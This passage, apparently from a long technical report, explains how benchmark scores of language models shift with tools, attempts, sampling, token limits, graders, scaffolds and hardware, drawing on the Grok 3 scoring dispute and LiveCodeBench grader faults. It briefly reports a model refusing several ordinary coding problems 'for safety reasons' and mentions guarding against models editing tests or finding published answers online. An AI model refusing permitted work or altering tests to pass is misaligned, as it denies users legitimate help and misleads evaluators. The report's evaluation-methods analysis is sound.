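Comparing one model's score with tools to another's score without them can reverse their ranking. The smaller gpt-oss model with tools beats o4-mini without them by 6.0 points, but it scores slightly lower than o4-mini when both have tools or neither does.

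A published chart can mix scores obtained with and without tools. OpenAI's AIME 2025 chart for the gpt-oss release is headed "With Tools" and shows gpt-oss-120b at 97.9 and o3-mini at 86.5, but OpenAI tested o3-mini without tools and marked it with an asterisk. The difference in the chart is 11.4 points. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b scores 92.5, which reduces the difference to 6.0 points.

Python helps on the AIME because some of its problems have few enough cases to check one by one. An example is counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 exactly once and are divisible by 22. By hand, one can use the rule that a number is divisible by 11 if the sums of its alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so each sum must be 18. There are eight ways to choose the four digits for the alternate positions that include the last one. Each choice contains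 two even digits that could come last, which leaves 6 arrangements for the rest of that group and 24 for the other group. The answer is 8 × 2 × 6 × 24 = 2,304.

A program can generate all 40,320 arrangements and count the multiples of 22 without using the divisibility rule or the argument about sums, and it won't miss a case if the loop is correct. The AIME grades only the final integer, so a correct enumeration earns full credit. Some problems have infinitely many cases, or too many to enumerate, and the model has to find a bound or a simpler description before code can help.

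The same tools make less difference on tests that involve little enumeration. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, OpenAI found that they raised scores by 0.8 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2.7 points for gpt-oss-20b at high effort.

Web search raises a different problem because the model may find the answer online. In its tests with browsing, OpenAI blocked some websites and had another model check each attempt for signs that it had found a published solution. OpenAI counted flagged attempts as wrong. "With tools" is therefore too vague for a test whose solutions are online, because search and Python help in different ways.

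### The dispute over Grok 3's scores

On February 19, 2025, a week after the AIME 2025 problems came out, xAI published benchmark scores for its Grok 3 models. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives Grok 3 a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, labelled cons@64, which means a majority vote among 64 answers. The chart showed the gain from voting as a lighter-coloured section above the one-attempt score. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores with and without voting, along with the score for OpenAI's o3-mini in the comparison.

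| Model | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6 | not shown |

With 64 attempts against o3-mini's one, Grok 3 leads by 6.7 points. With one attempt each, it trails by 9.3, or about three problems.

On February 20, Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" but wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts and reports an OpenAI employee's complaint that xAI's chart left out o3-mini's cons@64 score.

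Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had used this kind of chart. In the o1 announcement, solid bars show one-attempt scores and shaded areas show a majority vote among 64 answers. However, Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI later used the votes to show that a single attempt by o3-mini at high effort beat the older o1, even when o1 had 64. In xAI's chart, the extra attempts put xAI's own models ahead.

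Power's criticism holds for AIME 2025, but his claim about every evaluation is harder to support. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 3's reasoning models beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The Grok models used a large but unspecified amount of computation, so it isn't clear whether they would have scored higher with one attempt per problem.

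An X user called Teortaxes argued that o3-mini's one-attempt score also deserved more scrutiny, because the high effort setting uses extra compute too. The number of tokens generated in one attempt can vary widely between models. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues recorded an average of 23,819 tokens per problem for o4-mini-high and 1,133 for GPT-4o, so one o4-mini-high attempt generates about as many tokens on average as 21 GPT-4o attempts.

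*Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the lighter part of xAI's chart "not a fair comparison" but also "not lying". This seems about right, since xAI disclosed the method but applied it to only one side. Including a cons@64 score for o3-mini would have made the comparison fair. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score but 8.8 to Grok 3 mini's, so it's hard to guess what o3-mini would have scored.

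xAI's page is less clear about LiveCodeBench. It gives Grok 3 a score of 79.4% just after the AIME result, without stating whether this score also used 64 attempts. Programs are hard to compare for a majority vote, so a reader can't assume that the same method applies.

By August 2026, xAI was describing its comparisons differently. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post about the Grok 4.6 launch, quotes a footnote in which xAI says it used the best self-reported or publicly available score for each rival. Rivals had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. Using the best available scores avoids understating rivals, but it doesn't ensure that every model had the same tools or number of attempts.

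### Testing a product and comparing models

Whether a score with tools is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone choosing an assistant for math homework can reasonably consider o4-mini's 99.5% score if their version can run Python. A researcher comparing o4-mini's reasoning with another model's needs to test both under the same conditions.

A product test has to specify which version of the product it used, because versions can differ in the tools they include. When Zheng and colleagues tested o4-mini-high, the web version had a terminal and other tools, but the version they used through OpenAI's API did not. Their score of 2116 was therefore a reasonable estimate for a developer using the API without adding tools, but it could be too low for someone using the web version.

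| Condition | Test of a product | Comparison of models |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | those that the product gives its users | the same tools for every model, or none |
| Attempts | as many as the product makes for one request | the same number for every model |
| Choice of answer | whatever the product does, without the answer key | the same method for every model |
| Reasoning effort | the setting that users get | a similar token or cost budget |
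| Problems and grading | the same for every product | the same for every model |
| Also report | price and waiting time | tokens used per problem |

A product that internally generates 64 answers and returns the most common one could fairly report the accuracy of those returned answers as its score, since the user gets each one from a single request. Its price and waiting time would reflect the extra work. To compare the underlying model with another, an evaluator would have to give both models 64 attempts or limit them to the same total number of tokens.

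Removing tools from every model doesn't always make a comparison fair. If a developer trained a model to compile its programs as it works, as Zheng and colleagues suspect for o4-mini, a test without a compiler may underestimate how well the model can design algorithms. Giving every model the same terminal can also favour a model whose developer trained it with that terminal.

Reporting scores both with and without tools lets readers see the effect of the tools and choose the relevant score. OpenAI did this for each gpt-oss model, using one attempt and the same effort level in both conditions. To separate the effects of tools and attempts, an evaluator needs four results per model: one attempt and several attempts, each with and without tools.

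## Setting generation limits and grading rules

Evaluators can agree on the problems, tools and number of attempts but still choose different prompts, sampling settings, limits on answer length and graders. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected such settings for 21 open models with published AIME 2024 scores. Where the developers stated them, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, limits on answer length from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and attempts per problem from 1 to 64.

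Hochlehnert and colleagues then measured the effect of these choices on nine open models. They kept the software and hardware fixed and changed one setting at a time. Most of their AIME 2024 results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds (the numbers that initialize a model's random choices). All nine were small models from early 2025, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained directly or indirectly on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The effects may be quite different in size for current large models, for which the evidence is newer but less complete.

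### Prompt and chat template

A chat template is a fixed layout that uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. Developers train each chat model on a particular template, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that these models score lower when the harness leaves it out. The models did best with their own template and a prompt written for mathematics. Base models, which have had no chat training, may do better with the bare question.

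Smaller changes to the prompt matter less. Zhu and colleagues put the instruction to reason step by step and box the answer before the AIME question instead of after it. Scores changed by less than 2 points and usually fell. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with a single setup varied by about as much, so this range isn't good evidence that the prompt or temperature affected scores.

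On multiple-choice tests, some open-source harnesses always list the correct answer as option A. When Zhu and colleagues moved it to another position on GPQA-Diamond, scores fell, usually by more than 5 points.

### Turning reasoning off

Evaluators can try to measure a model "without reasoning" by asking for only the final answer, but many models write out their working anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 36 models, 29 of them open models of up to 35 billion parameters.

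The models answered the same questions under three conditions. In the chain-of-thought condition, the evaluator prompted the model to reason step by step. In the "requested" answer condition, the evaluator prompted it to give only the final answer. In the "forced" answer condition, the evaluator wrote the opening of the reply, such as the start of the answer box, and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

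When asked for only the final answer to a question that came down to dividing 10 by 2/3, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens and explained the rule for dividing by a fraction. Across the 29 open models, 43% of the answers requested this way on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, ran past 16 tokens. These long answers were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models were right 46.9% of the time with chain-of-thought, but only 17.7% of the time when the evaluator forced a short answer.

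The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. Its MATH-500 score with chain-of-thought was 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones, so the model's two scores "without reasoning" differ by 13.3 points.

The definition also affects which models seem to gain most from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues switched from requested to forced answers, the order of the gains reversed for 18% to 21% of model pairs, depending on the benchmark. Switching between two random prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, rewording the sentence that asks for the final answer reversed 13% of pairs with requested answers, compared with 1% with forced answers.

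Multiplying the gain over forced answers by the share of requested answers that were short gives a rough conversion. Qwen4-Max gave short answers to 21% of the questions, and the gain over forced answers was 16.0 points, so the estimate is 16.0 × 0.21 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. On MATH-500, this conversion cut reversed pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406. It failed on HotpotQA, a reading benchmark where a long answer may just be a long name.

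The requested score is more useful to someone who plans to ask a model for quick answers. The forced score is a better measure of what the model can do without written reasoning, although it may also count a correct answer in an odd format as wrong. According to Ariel and colleagues, three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off in their flagship models. Any score "without reasoning" for these models therefore depends on how the evaluator asks for the answer or begins it for the model.

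### Temperature

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. Varying top_p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, changed scores by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to improve peak scores but made scores less stable.

Part of the 15-point difference must be due to chance. Single runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the highest and lowest of eleven ten-run averages would differ by about 5 points even if temperature had no effect. The researchers recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, which is safer to do on problems that don't count toward the reported score.

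Temperature seems to matter less in newer models, and some don't let evaluators set it. When Ariel and colleagues tested five models on MATH-500, switching between temperature 0.7 and always taking the most likely token changed the measured gains from chain-of-thought by less than a point. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 families and Google's Gemini models with extended thinking among those that don't accept a temperature setting. The software for *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) requests temperature 0 from every model, but GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 don't accept it and run at their providers' defaults. A statement that all models ran at temperature 0 may therefore be wrong for some of them.

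### Token limit

The limit on response length usually covers the reasoning as well as the final answer. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning may never give an answer, and the harness then counts the problem as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores, and that responses close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. A higher limit would not have corrected all of these, because longer responses were more often wrong even when the model finished them.

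Default token limits can be far too low for reasoning models. NVIDIA's harness allows 4,096 new tokens by default for a LiveCodeBench task, but even 128,000 was sometimes too few in *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026). That study tested whether a model does better when it plans and delegates work to fresh copies of itself, and also ran each model normally, with one call per problem. It used the 100 newest hard problems in LiveCodeBench's release_v6, with five passes per model.

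In those single calls, Qwen3.8-27B reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 attempts. At least 115 of those replies still contained a program, because the model had often written one and then kept checking it. The harness could extract these programs from the unfinished replies. A harness that accepted only finished replies would have given a lower score.

Raising the limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens increased the model's score from 66.8% to 70.0%. Gao and colleagues generated the answers at the higher limit, graded them, then cut each one off at 128,000 tokens and graded it again. Both scores come from the same answers, so random variation between runs can't explain the difference. The method works because the model isn't given the limit while it writes.

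With a limit of 250,000 tokens, 124 of the 500 attempts still reached the limit, and 21 contained no code. In eight of those 21, the model became unstable while reasoning and used up the whole limit, in one case after repeating the same phrase 7,743 times. Claude Fable 5 reached the 128,000-token limit in three of 500 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna never did. The same limit can therefore lower one model's score without affecting another's.

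### Random seed

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with 20 seeds and saw AIME 2024 scores vary by up to 15 points. They describe the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure must be a range, because the standard deviation of a single run's score can't exceed 9.1 points when the attempts at the 30 problems are independent.

This much noise can create an apparent improvement. The three OpenRS models, which were trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested them on AIME 2024 over ten seeds and measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, not significantly different from the 28.7% they measured for R1-Distill-1.5B. DeepScaleR, also trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 37.0%, a significant improvement.

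Averaging several attempts divides the noise by roughly the square root of their number. A standard deviation of 4.8 points for a single run should therefore fall to about 1.7 with eight attempts per problem and 0.8 with 32. The measured values are close. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) finds a standard deviation of 2.0 points for avg@8 on AIME 2024, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) finds 0.7 to 1.2 for avg@32. Pass@8 is much noisier than avg@8, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points in *Stepwise Think-Critique* for the same model and answers.

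Larger models are not always more stable. *TGRL* (2026) reports standard deviations of typically 1 to 4 points for avg@16 on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Independent attempts at 30 problems should produce a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points for avg@16, so something besides sampling may have varied at the upper end of that range, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Gao and colleagues ran 2026 models on 100 coding problems, and their published intervals imply a standard deviation between single passes of 0.8 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 4.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

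Repeated attempts help only if each one has its own seed. Zhu and colleagues tested models on three benchmarks with 16 different seeds, running each problem 16 times with the same seed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average never changed after the first attempt in 37 of the 48 combinations of seed and benchmark. An avg@16 score reported from one of these would be the score of a single run. The larger models' results took longer to settle, probably because small numerical differences between attempts changed some answers.

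Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of attempts:

N ≥ (z × s / ε)²,

where s is the standard deviation between single runs, ε is the acceptable error and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. If s is 6 points and the acceptable error is 1 point, N is 98. Their four R1-Distill models needed 73 to 116 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, but only 14 to 28 on GPQA-Diamond, which has more questions. These numbers make a rerun on the same problems stable and don't cover the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

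### Hardware and model provider

Different GPUs and software can round numbers slightly differently. This can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five compute clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for R1-Distill-7B.

Chance probably accounts for much of this. Single runs of the 7B model have a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would differ by about 4.6 points even on identical hardware. The 8-point difference is harder to explain by chance alone. When Zhu and colleagues split a model across two GPUs instead of running it on one, scores changed by less than 2 points, in no consistent direction.

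Evaluators who don't run a model themselves send requests to a company that hosts it. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, with four runs each, and found differences between providers for every model. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no request errors remain in the results on its own benchmarking site.

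Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or cut-off replies before reaching the token limit, or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b did not reach Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to providers, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators because new models are the ones they most want to test quickly.

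If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but 10% of its requests fail and are graded as wrong, its score is 0.9 × 80% = 72%. If the failure rate stays the same, more runs give a more precise estimate of the 72% but don't correct the error. If the failure rate changes over time, it also adds noise. Gao and colleagues found that routing through OpenRouter was their main source of variation between runs, so they fixed one provider for each model in their main experiment.

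The programming interface can also affect scores, particularly for agents that make many calls per task. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on the agent benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

### Extracting the answer

After the model replies, the harness has to find the answer and decide whether it matches the reference answer. Ariel and colleagues graded mathematical answers both strictly, by the required format, and by content. Human raters confirmed that 98.1% of the answers rejected by the strict grader but accepted by the content grader were correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a grader that recognizes equivalent expressions. Recognizing them matters less for the AIME, where every answer is an integer, but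 the harness still has to find that integer in the reply.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two public harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy, using the same models, hardware and sampling settings. Harnesses differ in their prompt templates and in how they extract answers. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 in both. They call such differences generally small, at 1 to 2 points, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy, a gap of 4.5 points. With only three seeds per harness, the standard error of that gap is about 2.6 points, so it may be due to chance.

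The harness also needs a rule for replies that contain no answer. Claude Fable 5 refused for safety reasons in six of its 500 attempts at the hard LiveCodeBench problems. Gao and colleagues counted these as failures, which lowered the model's score by at most 1.2 points.

### Program tests and time limits

For code, the grader runs the program on private tests. When Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench, they tried between 0 and 100 tests per problem. Scores fell quickly with the first few tests and then levelled off, so they chose about 20 to balance speed and rigour. They later removed many more tests to make a faster suite, which is now the default. They describe its estimates as similar to those of the original suite, which evaluators can still select with the option "not_fast". NVIDIA's harness offers the full suite as a separate task, so two results on the same problems can come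 from different tests.

With fewer tests, more wrong programs pass. In *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, the scores of every model, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell as the number of tests increased.

A contest site's own tests can miss errors. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI agents write new tests for 106 AtCoder problems and checked 20,375 human submissions that the site had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and the combined tests of five agents exposed 906 (4.4%). The true number of wrong programs is probably higher. LiveCodeBench takes its AtCoder tests from the site, so it has the same gaps, although models may make different mistakes from people.

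The effect on a score depends on another rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) measured this rate on a set of training problems. It averaged 8.27% with the original tests and 2.11% after the researchers added generated ones. If f is this rate and s is the share of programs that are really correct, then

reported score = s + (1 − s) × f.

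If the tests pass 8.27% of incorrect programs, a model whose programs are correct 60% of the time scores 63.3%, and one whose programs are correct 90% of the time scores 90.8%. Weak tests therefore raise the weaker model's score more, which shrinks the measured gap from 30 points to 27.5.

Adding tests can also do harm. In the same study, the stricter tests rejected some programs labelled as correct on 134 of 257 problems. Some of those labels were wrong, but in other cases the new tests were too strict, and the researchers removed those problems.

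Graders also stop programs that run too long. EvalScope allows six seconds per test by default. A correct program can exceed the limit on a busy machine, and Jain and colleagues estimate that this changes LiveCodeBench scores by less than 0.5 points. If the variation is larger, they advise running fewer grading processes at once or raising the limit.

### Faults in the LiveCodeBench grader

LiveCodeBench's public errata list includes nine problems with several valid answers, two that require interaction with the contest site's judge, and three with faulty tests. No model can solve the two interactive problems, so they lower every score equally, by about 0.2 points on the 1,055 problems of release_v6. Problems with several valid answers affect scores unevenly, because the grader accepts only one answer and a model may give a different one.

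Among their 100 problems, Gao and colleagues found four more with several valid answers that the list leaves out. One of them has a real number as its answer. The contest accepts small rounding errors, but LiveCodeBench's grader requires an exact text match. Accepting all valid answers raised scores by 1 to 3 points.

Gao and colleagues found a larger fault in how the grader supplies input. The grader returned the first line on every call to `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, one of several ways to read input line by line in Python. A program that expected a list on the second line would get the first line again and fail, even if its algorithm was correct. After fixing the fault, they regraded the stored programs without running any model again. These are the results for five models with one call per problem.

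| Model | Original score | Input fix | Valid-answer fix | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78.8 | +2.4 | +3.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.8 | +8.4 | +2.6 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.4 | +8.0 | +2.0 | 70.4 |

Claude Fable 5 never read input in the affected way, while the GPT-5.6 models often did. The input fix alone added 12.6 points to Terra's score in the setup with planning and delegation. Terra trails Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 9.0 points in the table, but by 3.4 points after both fixes. Much of the original gap thus came from a stylistic habit that would have made no difference on the contest site.

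### Programming language

LiveCodeBench's standard test is in Python. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on the same problems in 12 programming languages, using the contests from February to May 2025 and averaging ten runs per model. The table shows four of the models, with gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Python | C++ | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
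| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The Qwen model leads gpt-oss-120b by 2.9 points in Python and trails it by 22.8 in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scores nearly the same as DeepSeek-R1-0528 in Python but solves almost nothing in Rust. Every language had a six-second limit per test. Compiled Rust programs usually run much faster than Python ones, so the time limit probably doesn't explain the low Rust scores. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the sharp drops to overfitting to Python.

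Python scores on *Multi-LCB* are not quite comparable with ordinary LiveCodeBench scores, because *Multi-LCB* converts LeetCode problems, which normally ask for a function, so that the program reads input and prints output. The original Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 58.9% in Python on *Multi-LCB*, compared with the 55.7% that Qwen lists for problems from the same months.

### Which settings matter most

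The measured effects come from different models and benchmarks, so their order is only approximate.

| Setting | Measured effect | Tested on | Do more attempts reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python or Rust | 62 points for one model | *Multi-LCB* | no |
| Random seed, one attempt | up to 15 | small models, AIME 2024 | yes |
| Temperature | up to 15, partly chance | small models, AIME 2024 | only the chance part |
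| Requested or forced short answer | 13.3 | Qwen4-Max, MATH-500 | no |
| Fault in reading input | 0 to 12.6 | 2026 models, hard LiveCodeBench problems | no |
| Compute cluster | up to 8, partly chance | small models, AIME 2024 | mostly |
| lighteval or evalchemy | 0 and 4.5 | two small models, AIME 2024 | only the chance part |
| Limit of 128,000 or 250,000 tokens | 3.2 | Qwen3.8-27B, hard LiveCodeBench problems | no |
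| Only one valid answer accepted | 1 to 3 | 2026 models, hard LiveCodeBench problems | no |
| Position of the instruction | under 2 | R1-Distill models, AIME | only the chance part |
| Timing of the grader | under 0.5 | LiveCodeBench | not reliably |

Failed requests have no fixed place in this order because their effect depends on how many fail. A low token limit could rank much higher for a model that generates long reasoning.

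Running more attempts averages out random variation, but it doesn't correct a fault that affects every attempt in the same way, and it can make a wrong score look precise. After five passes, GPT-5.6 Terra's corrected score was 80.8%, with a 95% interval of ±1.0 point. Under the original grader, the same programs averaged 69.8%, which is 11 points lower.

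## Choosing the scaffold and machine for software-repository tasks

An evaluator can sensibly test a model on contest problems without letting it run code, but that restriction would remove most of a software-repository task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each pairs a bug report or feature request with the change that the project's maintainers accepted. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the change, and has to edit the files itself.

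One bug report concerns Django, a web framework whose login code queried the database even when there was no username. A model might search for the login function, write a short script to reproduce the fault, add a check that returns early, and run the project's existing tests. The scaffold returns the output of each command before the model chooses the next one. The harness then runs two groups of hidden tests, and the model has to pass both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one group that fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and another that passes on the old code and checks that the model hasn't broken anything else.

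In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model also works at a command line over many steps, but the tasks go beyond fixing bugs. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Such tasks can use a lot of memory, so the score depends on the machine as well as the scaffold.

### How much the scaffold changes the score

Scaffolds differ in the tools they provide. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes SWE-agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for code errors, and a search tool. The simpler mini-SWE-agent has only a bash shell, the standard Linux command line. Some other scaffolds generate several solutions and choose one, so their scores reflect several attempts per task.

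Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain give three older comparisons, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* ranking lists two newer models with more than one scaffold.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless) | 24.6 points |
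| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (standard) | 70.2% (custom) | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (Factory) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 2.8 |

The scaffold probably doesn't explain all of the DeepSeek difference, because DeepSeek ran one test and Epoch AI the other. But Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold, and the harness counted those runs as failures. A model can lose many points this way even when its programming ability isn't the problem.

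In the Vals AI results, the developers' own products did worse than mini-SWE-agent's bare shell. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which puts it 37th in the ranking instead of 19th. The Codex runs cost about half as much per problem as the mini-SWE-agent runs and took about a quarter of the time, so the model may have done less work. That explanation fits Factory's coding agent less well, because it scored 6.4 points lower than mini-SWE-agent even though it took nearly as long and cost $1.13 per problem, compared with $1.36.

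Smaller choices inside a scaffold can affect one model but not another. OpenAI found that a context limit of 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's solve rate by about 3% and changed o3's by less than 1%. In *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI says it gave GPT-5 a short prompt that emphasized checking its solutions thoroughly, and that the same prompt didn't help o3.

SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard that compares models given only a shell. They warn against assuming that results from its 1.x and 2.x releases are comparable. The 1.x releases extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to 0 where possible. The 2.x releases use the model's tool-calling interface and leave the temperature at its default.

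### Epoch AI's revised method

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a major change on February 12, 2026. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, task environments and token limits, then retested key models. It called the new edition v2.0.0 and removed older results from the default graph.

The changelog reports that performance improved "significantly" but gives no scores from before and after the upgrade. Even with those scores, the scaffold's contribution would be unclear because three parts of the setup changed together. A blog post, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, gives scores of 68% for GPT-5.1 and 74% for GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's scaffold. It compares the 68% with OpenAI's own 76.3%, but this is a difference between two evaluators, not the effect of the upgrade. Vals AI measured 69.8% and 75.8% for the same two models, within two points of Epoch AI's scores.

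In the revised setup, the model takes one action at a time and sees the result before the next. It has a bash shell, a text editor and a tool for applying patches. Epoch AI chose the editor and patch tools because they match those associated with Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming interfaces. After every turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left. The limit is 2 million new tokens per problem, plus 20 million tokens of repeated conversation history that the provider has stored. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in abnormal cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

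The model has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes any project history from after the original report, so the model can't look up the human fix. The prompt also tells the model not to modify the tests, partly because a working program could fail the hidden tests if the model renamed a function in both the code and the tests.

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. Some, for example, need network access or specify incompatible software versions. Excluding them probably has little effect on scores. On the official shell-only leaderboard, removing the same problems would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

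### OpenAI's 477 problems

OpenAI left out 23 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because the problems didn't run on its infrastructure. OpenAI lists all 23 by name and gives the scores on the remaining 477 as 69.1% for o3 and 68.1% for o4-mini. If s is the score on the 477 problems and m is the number of missing problems that the model would have solved, then

full score = (477s + m) / 500.

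Setting m to 0 and then to 23 gives the lowest and highest possible scores for the full set. The same calculation works for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI also tested without these problems.

| Model | Reported score on 477 | If it failed all 23 | If it solved all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 65.0% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

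OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the same 52.1% as a conservative figure, which is probably too low for a working test environment. Vals AI ran all 500 problems, and Claude Opus 5 failed only 15, so it must have solved at least eight of the 23 that OpenAI left out. If those 23 were about as hard for o3 as the rest, its score on all 500 would stay close to 69.1%.

Vals AI's score for GPT-5 on the full set is 69.0%, 5.9 points below OpenAI's. Given the bounds, missing problems can explain at most 3.4 of those points. The rest must come from other factors, such as the scaffold, the prompt, chance or reasoning effort. OpenAI used high effort, while Vals AI runs models with the provider's default configuration, which for GPT-5 means medium effort.

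### How the machine affects the score

A container is an isolated environment that holds a task's files and programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with container processor and memory limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends processor and memory amounts for every task, but evaluators must decide how strictly to enforce them.

Anthropic first treated the recommendation as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard maximum. Its system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommendation, even if the program needed the extra memory only for a moment. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, which used a service that let containers exceed the recommendation temporarily.

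Anthropic tested six settings, from a strictly enforced limit (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Up to 3x | 2.1% | about 2 points, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Between 1x and 3x, the infrastructure error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the change in score could have been due to chance (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Above 3x, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise.

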